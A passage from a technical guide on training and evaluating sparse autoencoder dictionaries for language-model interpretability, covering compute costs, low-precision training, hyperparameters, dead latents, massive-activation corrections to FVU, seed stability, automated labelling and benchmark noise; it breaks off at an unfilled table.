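The running example needs 8.6 GB by this formula, half of it for the latents. The first 16 layers of Llama take another 9 GB and the forward pass takes 2 or 3 GB, so everything fits on a 24 GB card if the activation buffer stays in ordinary RAM. Halving the batch to 2,048 tokens saves 2.1 GB. An 80 GB card has room for about 250,000 latents in full precision alongside the same 16 layers.

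*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes a single-GPU run of this kind with 131,072 latents, 500 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and batches of 2,048. The formulas give 26 GB for the dictionary and about six hours on an H100 for layer 8.

### Comparing the estimates with reported runs

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a run of 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one H100. For Gemma 2 2B, the formulas give 10 minutes with 16K latents and 15 minutes with 64K, so the assumed speed is about right for recent code.

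Older runs could be much slower. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), training each dictionary of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small took 20 hours on one A100, using a billion tokens. Each run averaged about 7 trillion operations per second, and at 100 trillion it would have taken 1.3 hours. If the training used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for which an A100 is rated at only 19.5 trillion operations per second, that would explain most of the gap.

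Wang and colleagues trained 30 dictionaries for each of three models on two A800s, which have the same rated speed as A100s. The speeds in this table assume that all 30 dictionaries for a model shared one harvest.

| Model | Reported time for 30 dictionaries | Operations | Implied speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 hours | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 66 trillion per second |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37 hours | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 28 trillion per second |
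| Gemma 2 9B | 60 hours | 15 × 10¹⁸ | 35 trillion per second |

The Gemma 2 9B time in the last section suggests that the dictionaries probably shared a harvest. The Gemma 2 2B time is stronger evidence, since separate harvests would have required about 370 trillion operations per second from cards rated at 312 trillion. Thirty dictionaries in 17 hours averages 34 minutes each, but training one alone would take longer because it would still require the whole harvest.

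The same applies to an informal estimate that training six 16K dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with 200 million tokens costs $1, including the cost of generating the activations. The formulas give 1.2 H100-hours, or about $3.50, if all six dictionaries use the same set of activations. At $3 per hour, reaching $1 would require running the H100 at 90% of its rated speed, so the estimate is realistic only with a cheaper GPU.

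Since speeds vary this much, it's worth timing a few hundred steps before starting a long run. With batches of 4,096, 500 million tokens take about 122,000 steps, so each extra 0.01 seconds per step adds about 20 minutes.

### Training in lower precision

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and often time. chanind-goodfire tested eleven ways of doing this on BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, 100 of them active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens. Some recipes stored the weights in bfloat16 or ran the matrix multiplications in fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Others also compressed Adam's two averages.

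The error column gives each dictionary's reconstruction error relative to the full-precision dictionary's, measured on Gemma 2 2B activations at the start of a sequence. These activations have about 14 times the norm of ordinary ones and were excluded from training. The last two columns are for 1,048,576 latents on one H100 (1 GiB is 1.07 GB).

| Weights and multiplications | Adam's averages | Error on sequence starts | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
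|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 | doesn't fit | – |
| bfloat16 | 32-bit | 0.99 | – | – |
| fp8, one scale per matrix | 16-bit or wider | 0.98 | – | – |
| fp8, one scale per row | 16-bit or wider | 1.03 | – | – |
| fp8, one scale per row, more precise gradient | 16-bit or wider | 1.05 | – | – |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 1.2 | 54.4 GiB | 0.80 |
| bfloat16 | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.1 | 45.5 GiB | 0.81 |
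| bfloat16 | 8-bit integers | 23 | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 |
| bfloat16 | 4-bit integers | 24 | 77.3 GiB | 0.99 |
| fp8, one scale per row | 8-bit integers | 31 | 45.5 GiB | 0.84 |
| bfloat16 | fp8 | 66 | 45.5 GiB | 0.76 |

Low-precision weights and multiplications did almost no harm. SAELens warns against training in bfloat16, but the Goodfire recipes kept a few sensitive operations in 32 bits, which may explain the better result. The trouble began when Adam's averages dropped to 8 bits without stochastic rounding. (Five of the eleven errors, those from 0.98 to 1.2 other than the baseline, come from a single run each.)

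Stochastic rounding helps because many updates to the averages are smaller than one rounding step. Suppose an average can only be a whole number, and an update should raise it from 100 to 100.1. Ordinary rounding returns it to 100 every time. The stochastic method stores 101 10% of the time, so over many updates the average moves at the right rate. Stochastic rounding added 1.6% to the step time and needed no extra memory.

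The 4-bit recipe used more memory than the 8-bit one because the library expanded both averages to 32 bits at the same time during each update. This fault in the library can be fixed, but the 4-bit recipe also did worse on quality.

**What standard benchmarks missed.** The main quality test used simple classifiers trained on one, two or five latents for 113 tasks. Its score, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Using 8-bit averages lowered the score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the spread between full-precision runs with different random seeds. A test of editing latents on Gemma showed no clear harm either. Only 4-bit averages did measurable harm on both models.

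The clearest evidence that the classifier test is insensitive comes from twelve dictionaries with 8-bit averages, which varied in width and amount of data. They all scored between 0.775 and 0.792, even though their error on sequence starts ranged from 8 to 5,508 times their error on ordinary tokens.

This failure matters less to someone who drops the first token, as recommended earlier, because they never encode the activations on which these dictionaries failed. On ordinary tokens, 8-bit averages lowered explained variance only from 0.815 to 0.806. The failure is more serious for someone who inserts reconstructions at every position, or who studies text where other tokens have unusually large activations. Full precision doesn't fully prevent the problem. As the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, the full-precision error on sequence starts also rose, from 2.8 to 17 times the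 ordinary error.

**Drifting sparsity.** Dictionaries with learned thresholds had a different problem, because their sparsity changed with numerical precision. With the same data and sparsity penalty, L0 ended at 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit averages and 86 with stochastic rounding added. The full-precision run ended furthest from the target of 100, but its penalty could have been adjusted. The 8-bit runs were closer only because rounding left their threshold updates at about one-thirteenth of the full-precision size, so the thresholds barely rose.

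In a shorter test with one seed, L0 was 331 with 8-bit averages, 20 with full precision, and 27 with 32-bit averages for the thresholds alone. The problem was not visible in the training loss, so L0 has to be plotted separately.

A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents trained on one H100 that also held Gemma 2 2B, using 56.5 GiB and taking 0.78 seconds per step. This required bfloat16 weights, 8-bit averages and recomputation, in which the program discards large intermediate results and computes them again when it needs them. At 524,288 latents, recomputation halved memory use and made each step 39% slower.

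The test lasted 200 steps, which is enough to show that such a dictionary fits in memory but too short to show its quality. Once memory is sufficient, training time becomes the limit. At the same speed, 500 million tokens would take 27 hours, and the 16 billion that Lieberum and colleagues used for this width would take 35 days.

All eleven recipes at first ran out of memory at the same width because of a bug. The program converted the largest array to 32 bits whenever it combined the array with one of a few small 32-bit quantities, such as a bias. Fixing this cut peak memory at 262,144 latents from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB.

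The running example doesn't need 8-bit averages, because everything already fits in memory. It is safer to store the weights and averages in 32 bits and run the multiplications in 16 bits. In SAELens, the settings `autocast=True` and `autocast_lm=True` do this, and according to the documentation they increase speed dramatically.

### Learning rate, batch size and sparsity

Published settings are similar enough to give a good starting point.

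| Source | Latents | Learning rate | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 24,576 | 0.0004 | 4,096 |
| Wang and colleagues | 16,384 | 0.0003 | 2,048 |
| *Aligned Training* | 4K to 64K | 0.0003 | 2,048 |
| chanind-goodfire | 32,768 | 0.0003 | 4,096 |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | 131,072 | 0.0001 | 2,048 |
| Ghilardi and colleagues | 12,288 to 32,768 | 0.00023 to 0.00014 | 131,072 to 32,768 |

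**Learning rate.** Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that still converges falls as 1/√m. Ghilardi and colleagues turned this into a rule:

learning rate = 0.0002 / √(m / 16,384)

For 32,768 latents, the rule gives a learning rate of 0.00014, about half of what Goodfire used at that width. Trying 0.00007, 0.00014 and 0.0003 covers the likely range. These values assume activations scaled to a standard size, and the same learning rate can behave very differently on raw activations.

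The best learning rate also depends on the length of the run. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence was about four times smaller than the rate that gave the lowest error for a limited amount of compute. A rate chosen in a short trial will therefore tend to be too high for the final run.

Many recipes lower the learning rate over the last 20% of training. Gao and colleagues found no consistent gain in speed from such schedules, but in some runs they saw fewer dead latents after lowering the rate. They also kept a running average of the dictionary's weights, which made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate.

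Adam's epsilon is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Gradients averaged over a large batch can be so small that the usual value of 10⁻⁸ shrinks the updates. Gao and colleagues used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰.

**Batch size.** A large batch is mainly useful for spreading work over many GPUs. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 tokens for that reason, and found that batch size had little effect on the final error once the other settings were adjusted to suit it. On a single GPU, a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens uses less memory and allows more updates from the same number of tokens. Training on 500 million tokens gives about 122,000 updates with a batch size of 4,096, and about 3,800 with 131,072.

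**Sparsity target.** Activation rules without a fixed k require a search over sparsity penalties. Wang and colleagues tried six values from 0.012 to 0.06 for ReLU, and *Aligned Training* tried four from 0.025 to 0.07. Both raised the penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps, because a full penalty at the start can switch latents off before they have learned anything.

BatchTopK also needs a check of L0 on new text after training. L0 is exactly k throughout training, but a fixed threshold then replaces the batch selection. This threshold is usually a running average, which can lag behind the weights, so L0 may differ from k.

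### Dead latents and other failures

A dead latent gets no training signal from the reconstruction loss, so it tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found two effective remedies. One is to start the encoder as a copy of the decoder, transposed, so that each latent initially detects the same direction it writes. The other is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on what the rest of the dictionary missed:

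L_aux = ‖e − ê‖², where e = x − x̂

Here ê is a reconstruction of the error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the activation (−1, 0.2) was below every latent's threshold, so the error e is the whole vector. Suppose the dictionary also has a dead latent with direction (−0.6, 0.8). Its pre-activation is 0.76, so ê = (−0.456, 0.608) and the auxiliary loss is 0.46. Reducing this loss turns the latent towards (−1, 0.2), which the other latents fail to represent.

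Gao and colleagues added this loss with a weight of 1/32 and used about d/2 dead latents, which would be 2,048 for Llama-3.1-8B. It increased training compute by about 10%. In their tests, the number of dead latents rose early and then fell, so an early peak isn't a reason to stop a run.

A dictionary with few dead latents isn't necessarily good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the dead fraction measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and that matching the active latents to features of the model takes further evaluation. Ge and colleagues deleted weak latents after training, including any that were active on fewer than one token in a million. This makes the dictionary tidier, but it also removes latents for features that are that rare.

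At the other extreme, some latents are active on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues saw these become common as L0 approached d. On GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, dictionaries with an L0 of 512 matched known concepts less well than sparser ones. An L0 of 64 on Llama is far below that range, but such latents can also appear at ordinary sparsity, as they did in Gemma Scope.

| Sign during training | Likely cause | What to try first |
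|---|---|---|
| Loss jumps or becomes "not a number" | learning rate too high; unstable auxiliary loss | halve the rate, clip large gradients, skip the auxiliary loss on that batch |
| Dead latents still increasing halfway through | full penalty too early; encoder and decoder started independently; no auxiliary loss | slower penalty warm-up, then the two remedies above |
| L0 far from the target | wrong penalty; thresholds that barely move | change the penalty, keep the thresholds' averages in 32 bits |
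| L0 equal to k in training but not afterwards | BatchTopK threshold out of date | estimate the threshold again with the final weights |
| Many latents active on over 10% of tokens | L0 too high; no penalty on frequent latents | lower k, or add a penalty like the one in Gemma Scope 2 |
| FVU falls on training data but not on held-out text | too many passes over too few activations | collect more distinct activations |
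| FVU stays close to 1 | wrong scaling; a few huge activations dominating the loss | check the average norm and the excluded tokens |

SAELens can send L0, reconstruction error, explained variance and the number of dead latents to a dashboard during training. Its documentation suggests copying the settings from the `cfg.json` file of a published dictionary.

### Budgeting for a sweep

Choosing a learning rate and sparsity level usually takes more than one training run, and measuring how much results vary with the random seed always does. For their ReLU baseline on GPT-2 Small, for example, Gao and colleagues searched over four learning rates and five sparsity penalties. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results at four widths, with three seeds for a new method and five for each competing method, at 50 million tokens per run.

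The running example needs nine runs to cover every combination of three learning rates and three values of k. Each full run processes 640 million activations. Here are three ways to organise the runs on one H100.

| Plan | GPU time | Price at $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nine full runs, each with its own fresh activations | 55 hours | $165 |
| Nine full runs on 80 million stored activations | 11 hours | $33 |
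| Nine short runs of one pass each, then three full runs, all on the stored activations | 5.3 hours | $16 |

The third plan is the best value. Its three full runs could sensibly repeat the best short run at full length, once with the same settings, once with half the learning rate, and once with a second seed. The half-rate run is useful because short trials tend to favour high learning rates. If the project fixes L0, for example to match a published dictionary, three short runs are enough.

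These prices leave out failed runs, debugging and the researcher's time, which will usually cost more than the GPU. Doubling the estimate before asking for a budget is reasonable.

### Cheaper ways to train

In a single run on fresh activations, dictionary training takes 0.9 of the 4.8 hours. Eliminating that time entirely would shorten the run by less than a fifth, so the first priority is to avoid harvesting activations repeatedly.

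**Sharing one harvest.** Ghilardi and colleagues split the cost of covering a model's L layers into A for one harvest and T for training each dictionary:

total cost = A + LT

For 32 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B and 500 million tokens, A is 8.9 hours and LT is 28.6 hours, for a total of 37.5 hours. Harvesting separately for each layer would raise the total to about 171 hours. Training all 32 dictionaries at once needs 275 GB of memory. On one 80 GB card, they would have to train in several rounds, each with its own harvest, unless there is enough disk space to store the activations.

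**One dictionary for several layers.** Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so Ghilardi and colleagues grouped layers by the angle between their activations and trained one dictionary per group. With G groups, the compute required falls to A + GT. On three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, this saved 43 to 54%. FVU rose by about 0.015 on average, and the damage to predictions increased slightly.

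Grouping layers to share a dictionary worked better than spending the same compute on a smaller dictionary for every layer. On Pythia-1B, for example, the fraction of variance unexplained (lower is better) was 0.182 with groups and 0.188 with smaller dictionaries. Using 12 groups would cut the training time for Llama from 37.5 hours to about 20, though nobody has shown that the quality holds on a model of that size. Grouping saves no compute for someone who needs only one layer, and a shared dictionary is a poor choice for studying how neighbouring layers differ.

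**Switch SAEs** (Mudide et al.) divide the dictionary into smaller ones called experts. A router sends each activation to one expert, so with E experts, training takes about 12dm/E FLOPs per token. On GPT-2 Small, switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK dictionaries with about a tenth of the compute.

They needed more latents to do so. Two experts can't share a latent, so a feature that appears in activations sent to both has to be learned twice. In dictionaries of the same total width, 5 to 10% of latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none under TopK. Reconstruction was also worse at equal width, slightly for the residual stream and more for the other sites. At layer 8, explained variance fell from 0.989 to 0.987 on the residual stream and from 0.846 to 0.803 on attention outputs.

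Duplicate latents make a dictionary harder to interpret, because one concept then has several entries that are active on different tokens. With eight experts, the running example would save about 0.8 of its 4.8 hours, which hardly justifies the duplicates. Switch SAEs make more sense for very wide dictionaries or for stored activations on a weak GPU. In an informal test on a 16 GB card, a Switch SAE trained about ten times as fast as a TopK dictionary of the same width, but over 30% of its latents were dead until the author added a loss that spreads activations evenly over the experts.

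**Sparse kernels.** A kernel is a GPU routine for one operation. After the encoder picks the active latents, a sparse kernel can skip all the others. With 64 latents active out of 32,768, rebuilding an activation takes 0.5 million operations instead of 268 million. Gao and colleagues wrote such kernels for every large computation except the encoder's forward pass, which must calculate all the pre-activations. In theory, these kernels cut training from 12dm to 2dm operations per token without changing what the dictionary learns.

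The width at which training takes as much compute as a full forward pass then rises from 325,000 latents to about 2 million. For their dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues also split the weights 512 ways across GPUs. They selected the largest pre-activations in each part, then exchanged these between GPUs to find the k largest overall. They write that a simple implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at that scale.

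## Evaluating a dictionary, whether trained or loaded

A dictionary can describe the model poorly even if it passes the loading tests or its training run has converged. Passing the loading tests shows only that it produces the latents its publisher intended, and convergence shows only that the loss has stopped improving. The dictionary may still have a large error that isn't obvious from its reconstruction scores, and a second training run might produce different latents. The labels may also be wrong, or a simpler method may work better for the same task.

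### Massive activations and corrected FVU

FVU weights each direction in activation space in proportion to the variance along it. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction, FVU mostly measures how well the SAE reconstructs that direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which occur on a few tokens and always in the same few coordinates. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

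The size of this effect follows from splitting each error vector into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up, so if w₁ is PC1's share of the variance,

FVU = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_rest

Dictionaries trained on massive activations reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because errors there would dominate the loss. Setting FVU_PC1 to zero gives

FVU_rest ≈ FVU × 1/(1 − w₁)

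Suppose the total variance is 100, with 97 along PC1, and the squared error is 0.75, all of it outside PC1. FVU is then 0.0075, which looks excellent, but FVU outside PC1 is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25, or 33 times as high. For Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance (w₁) is 0.99888, so the same calculation gives a factor of 893. Delisle and Tan measured 891.

Computing the corrected figure directly is better than relying on the formula, which fails if the dictionary reconstructs PC1 badly. In this code, `X` holds activations from the evaluation text, one per row, and `X_hat` holds their reconstructions:

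```python
mu = X.mean(0)
v = torch.linalg.eigh(torch.cov(X.T))[1][:, -1]   # PC1, length 1

def without_pc1(y):
    return y - (y @ v)[:, None] * v

w1 = ((X - mu) @ v).pow(2).sum() / (X - mu).pow(2).sum()
fvu_rest = (without_pc1(X - X_hat).pow(2).sum()
            / without_pc1(X - mu).pow(2).sum())
```

Delisle and Tan computed the first principal component from 50,000 activations in 64-bit precision, which is sensible when some values are thousands of times larger than others.

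Whether the correction matters depends on which tokens you evaluate. This table shows PC1's share of the variance in contexts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS in the input | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
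| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

For the running example, dropping BOS solves the problem, since a share of 2.9% changes FVU by only about 3%. But BOS has to be in the model's input, because without it massive activations evidently appear on later tokens, and dropping the first position doesn't remove them. The Gemma row looks like the left-padding mistake described earlier, where BOS isn't in the first position of shorter texts. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia, neither exclusion helps, so the evaluation needs the corrected FVU or a filter on activation norms.

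### Corrected figures for released suites

Delisle and Tan also evaluated published dictionaries on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They followed each publisher's rules for excluding tokens and scaling activations, except in the sixth row, which includes the tokens with extreme norms that Qwen excluded from training.

| Dictionary | L0 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
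| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 16K | 82 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, 16K | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13, 16K | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Llama Scope, layer 16, 32K | 32 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 Small, layer 8, 32K | 32 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18, 64K, all tokens | 50 | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| the same, without extreme norms | 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |

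With BOS included, Llama Scope's figure is 0.371, about 45 times worse than the 0.008 of the dictionary that Delisle and Tan trained for the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Outside PC1, the figures are 0.378 and 0.255, a difference of only a factor of 1.5. Delisle and Tan's dictionary also had the advantage of twice as many active latents per token and was trained on the same kind of text as the test.

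The section on changed models cited a puzzlingly low FVU of 0.011, which Borobia and colleagues reported for an official Gemma 3 1B dictionary at layer 12. In the Gemma 3 row, Delisle and Tan got 0.166 at layer 13 with special tokens excluded, even though their dictionary had about twice as many active latents. The higher figure supports the suspicion that massive activations produced the lower one.

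The Qwen-Scope dictionary has a better ordinary FVU on all tokens than on the filtered set, even though its error outside PC1 is 20 times worse than predicting the mean. About 0.8% of tokens cause all of this excess error. Qwen didn't publish a cutoff, but the one suggested earlier, ten times the median norm, removed these tokens at all three layers tested. A cutoff of twenty times the median removed none at layer 30. Anyone inserting reconstructions into the model should keep the original activations for these tokens.

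People training their own dictionary can subtract the PC1 component from each activation before encoding and add it back after decoding. With the same k, this lowered the error outside PC1 by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama runs included BOS, so a run without BOS would probably gain less.

### Stability across training seeds

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can end with different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

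The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B, mentioned in the section on checking a loaded dictionary, comes from this test. On Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, two runs shared 42% of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of one dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others. The overlap was smaller for wider dictionaries and higher k, and grew with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

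In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, a much higher figure. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier one, because the model was small and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

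The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token loss. Automated explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

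An unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Suppose a concept fills a plane evenly, like positions on a circle. Three latents with directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct every vector in that plane, and so can three at 60°, 180° and 300°. But no latent in the first set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the second, so none counts as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found on GPT-2 that the unstable latents of different runs covered largely the same subspace.

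### Why the most important latents can be the least stable

A common way to choose latents for study is to set each one to zero in the reconstruction and rank them by how much the model's loss rises. In five of their ten models, Delisle and Tan found that only 5 to 11% of the top 50 latents in this ranking had a counterpart in another run, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary.

The first principal component (PC1) can also make ablation results misleading. For example, if an activation is (10, 0), with PC1 as the first coordinate, one latent with direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it if each has a value of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. If a researcher sets one of the two to zero, the reconstruction becomes (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), with a large second coordinate that the activation didn't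 have. The loss rises sharply, so the latent looks important, even though another training run could get the same reconstruction from a different pair.

Under TopK, these solutions have the same loss as long as k is at least 2. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its value is only 10, while the pair's values add up to 16.7. Consistent with this, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

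Someone with a finished dictionary can exclude from the ranking every latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. In nine models, this excluded 0.7 to 3.9% of active latents, and sharing among the new top 50 was 77.5 to 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B, sharing rose from 40 to 90%. On GPT-2, calculating the loss without the first position also raised sharing, from 5.5 to 70%.

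Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million distinct activations, so the percentages may differ for the large suites. But the cancellation could happen at any scale, and the filter takes one line of code.

### What someone with one published seed can conclude

A measurement of one latent remains valid even if other seeds would have produced different latents. If latent 512 is active on 90% of the French tokens in a test set and on few others, it's a good detector of French in that text. Claims about the dictionary as a whole depend more on the seed. For example, results from one seed aren't enough to establish how many features a model has for deception, or that it has none.

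A latent can also capture a real, interpretable pattern that a second training run misses. For example, one of Paulo and Belrose's latents was active on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the dictionary from the second run was active on characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text.

The direct test is to compare the latents that a project relies on with a second dictionary for the same site:

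```python
A = torch.nn.functional.normalize(sae_a.W_dec, dim=1)
B = torch.nn.functional.normalize(sae_b.W_dec, dim=1)
best = (A[chosen] @ B.T).max(dim=1).values   # 0.7 or more counts as a match
```

For Llama-3.1-8B, the 32K Llama Scope dictionary can first be compared with the 128K one. Training a second 32K dictionary on 80 million stored activations takes about 1.8 hours on an H100 and costs about $5. If the second dictionary's training recipe differs from the publisher's, a match between features is stronger evidence of stability than a match between two seeds of the same recipe, but a missing match could be due to the recipe.

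Comparisons between Gemma Scope dictionaries need more caution. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them it used the same random seed for every dictionary in the suite. Two of them may therefore agree more than dictionaries from independent runs would.

One extra run is weak evidence that a borderline latent is reproducible. A latent with a 50% chance of matching in any one run has only a 12.5% chance of matching in three out of three.

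### Automated labels

Published labels and their scores usually come from the automated procedure described earlier, in which a language model explains a latent and the explanation is scored on how well it predicts which texts activate that latent. The score depends heavily on which texts are tested.

Delisle and Tan used examples from separate articles to write and test labels for latents. The labelling model read up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, so it also had weak activations to explain. A different model then tested the label on up to 50 active and 50 inactive examples. In a harder version of the test, the inactive examples activated another latent with a similar direction.

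The scores for 100 randomly chosen latents on Llama-3.1-8B are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model writing the label | Random inactive texts | Inactive texts that activate a similar latent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The labels described the general subject but often omitted what distinguished a latent from its neighbours. A label such as "legal language" will score well when tested against random web pages, even if the latent is active only on disclaimers.

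Labels for the important but unstable latents from the ranking above scored lower than labels for random latents. On GPT-2, labels for the top 100 latents scored 0.47 when Qwen wrote them and 0.67 when Mistral did, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for random latents. Many researchers use this ranking to choose latents, so they can end up with ones whose labels are less reliable.

Even a high score can be misleading, because half of the test examples activate the latent, while very few tokens in ordinary text do. Suppose a latent is active on 2,000 of a million tokens, and its label correctly identifies 90% of active examples and 95% of inactive ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 92.5%. But across all million tokens, the label is much too broad, because it fits 1,800 tokens where the latent is active and about 50,000 where it isn't.

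A user therefore needs two rates for each latent that matters to the project:

- **Precision:** the share of the latent's active tokens on which the labelled concept is present. The sample should include weak activations.
- **Recall:** the share of tokens with the concept on which the latent is active. The texts must come from a source other than the latent's own examples, such as a keyword search or an existing labelled dataset.

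Fifty examples are enough to detect a bad label, since a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at that sample size.

Labelling a dictionary of 32,768 latents with Delisle and Tan's protocol, and testing the labels, takes about 360 million tokens. Each label needs about 1,000 tokens of examples to write and perhaps 10,000 to test, allowing 100 tokens for each prediction. Publishers therefore have good reason to score only a sample, and users to test only the latents they need.

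### Absorption

Absorption, introduced earlier with the French and legal text example, often causes low recall. Absorption is most likely when one concept implies another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that is inactive on "short" because the latent for "short" already includes the S direction. The S latent might be active on 95% of words starting with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

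SAEBench measures absorption in these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations to recognise words starting with a given letter.
2. Find the latent that does this best by itself. Add further latents only while each raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This avoids counting ordinary feature splitting as absorption.
3. Collect the test words that the probe gets right and the chosen latents miss.
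4. On those words, look for another active latent that has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe's direction and supplies at least 40% of the activation's component in that direction.

Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of 5 along the probe's direction, and the "short" latent has a value of 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with that direction. The latent then supplies 3 of the 5, or 60%, so this word counts as a case of absorption.

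Karvonen and colleagues first reported that ReLU dictionaries had less absorption than other kinds, but after improving their ReLU training, they found that these dictionaries had the most. They suspect that the earlier dictionaries scored well because many of their latents were dead. An absorption score should therefore come with the share of dead latents. Matryoshka dictionaries, the kind in Gemma Scope 2, scored best on absorption.

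First letters are easy to check but are an unusual concept, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee that latents for concepts such as deception or French have high recall. If recall is low, a user can combine several latents instead of relying on one.

### Controls with random models and random dictionaries

Interpretable latents do not necessarily reflect what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and according to Gerasimov and colleagues, automated labelling still gave plausible explanations. A likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which token it has read, and a latent active on one particular word is easy to explain.

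Karvonen and colleagues ran the same control on Pythia-1B with their own tests. Dictionaries for the trained model generally scored significantly higher than those for the random one, except on targeted probe perturbation (TPP). The two results are compatible, because training the model improves the scores, but a respectable score for one latent doesn't prove that the model learned the concept.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a user can create a randomly initialised model with `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config(config)`, collect activations at the same site and train a dictionary with the same settings. This takes as long as training the second-seed dictionary. The comparison should use the same number of latents and the same labelling prompt.

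A control that takes less compute leaves the model alone and randomises the dictionary. According to Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues (2026) reported that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A project can run this control on a loaded dictionary by replacing its directions with random ones and adjusting the thresholds until L0 matches the original. If the project's result is just as strong with the random dictionary, the learned directions didn't contribute to it.

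### SAEBench and its noise

SAEBench includes eight kinds of evaluation. Besides reconstruction, absorption and automated interpretability, it has sparse probing, which trains classifiers on a few latents, and RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents has the intended effect and no other. For example, RAVEL edits the latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then checks whether the model still associates the city with the French language. The other three are SCR and TPP, both covered in the section on changed models, and an unlearning test based on the biology experiment described there.

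Chanin checked how far these scores can be trusted. He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two single scores is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

where 2.78 is the 95% cutoff of the t distribution for five measurements. "Top 10" and similar entries give the number of latents that the test sets to zero.

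| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
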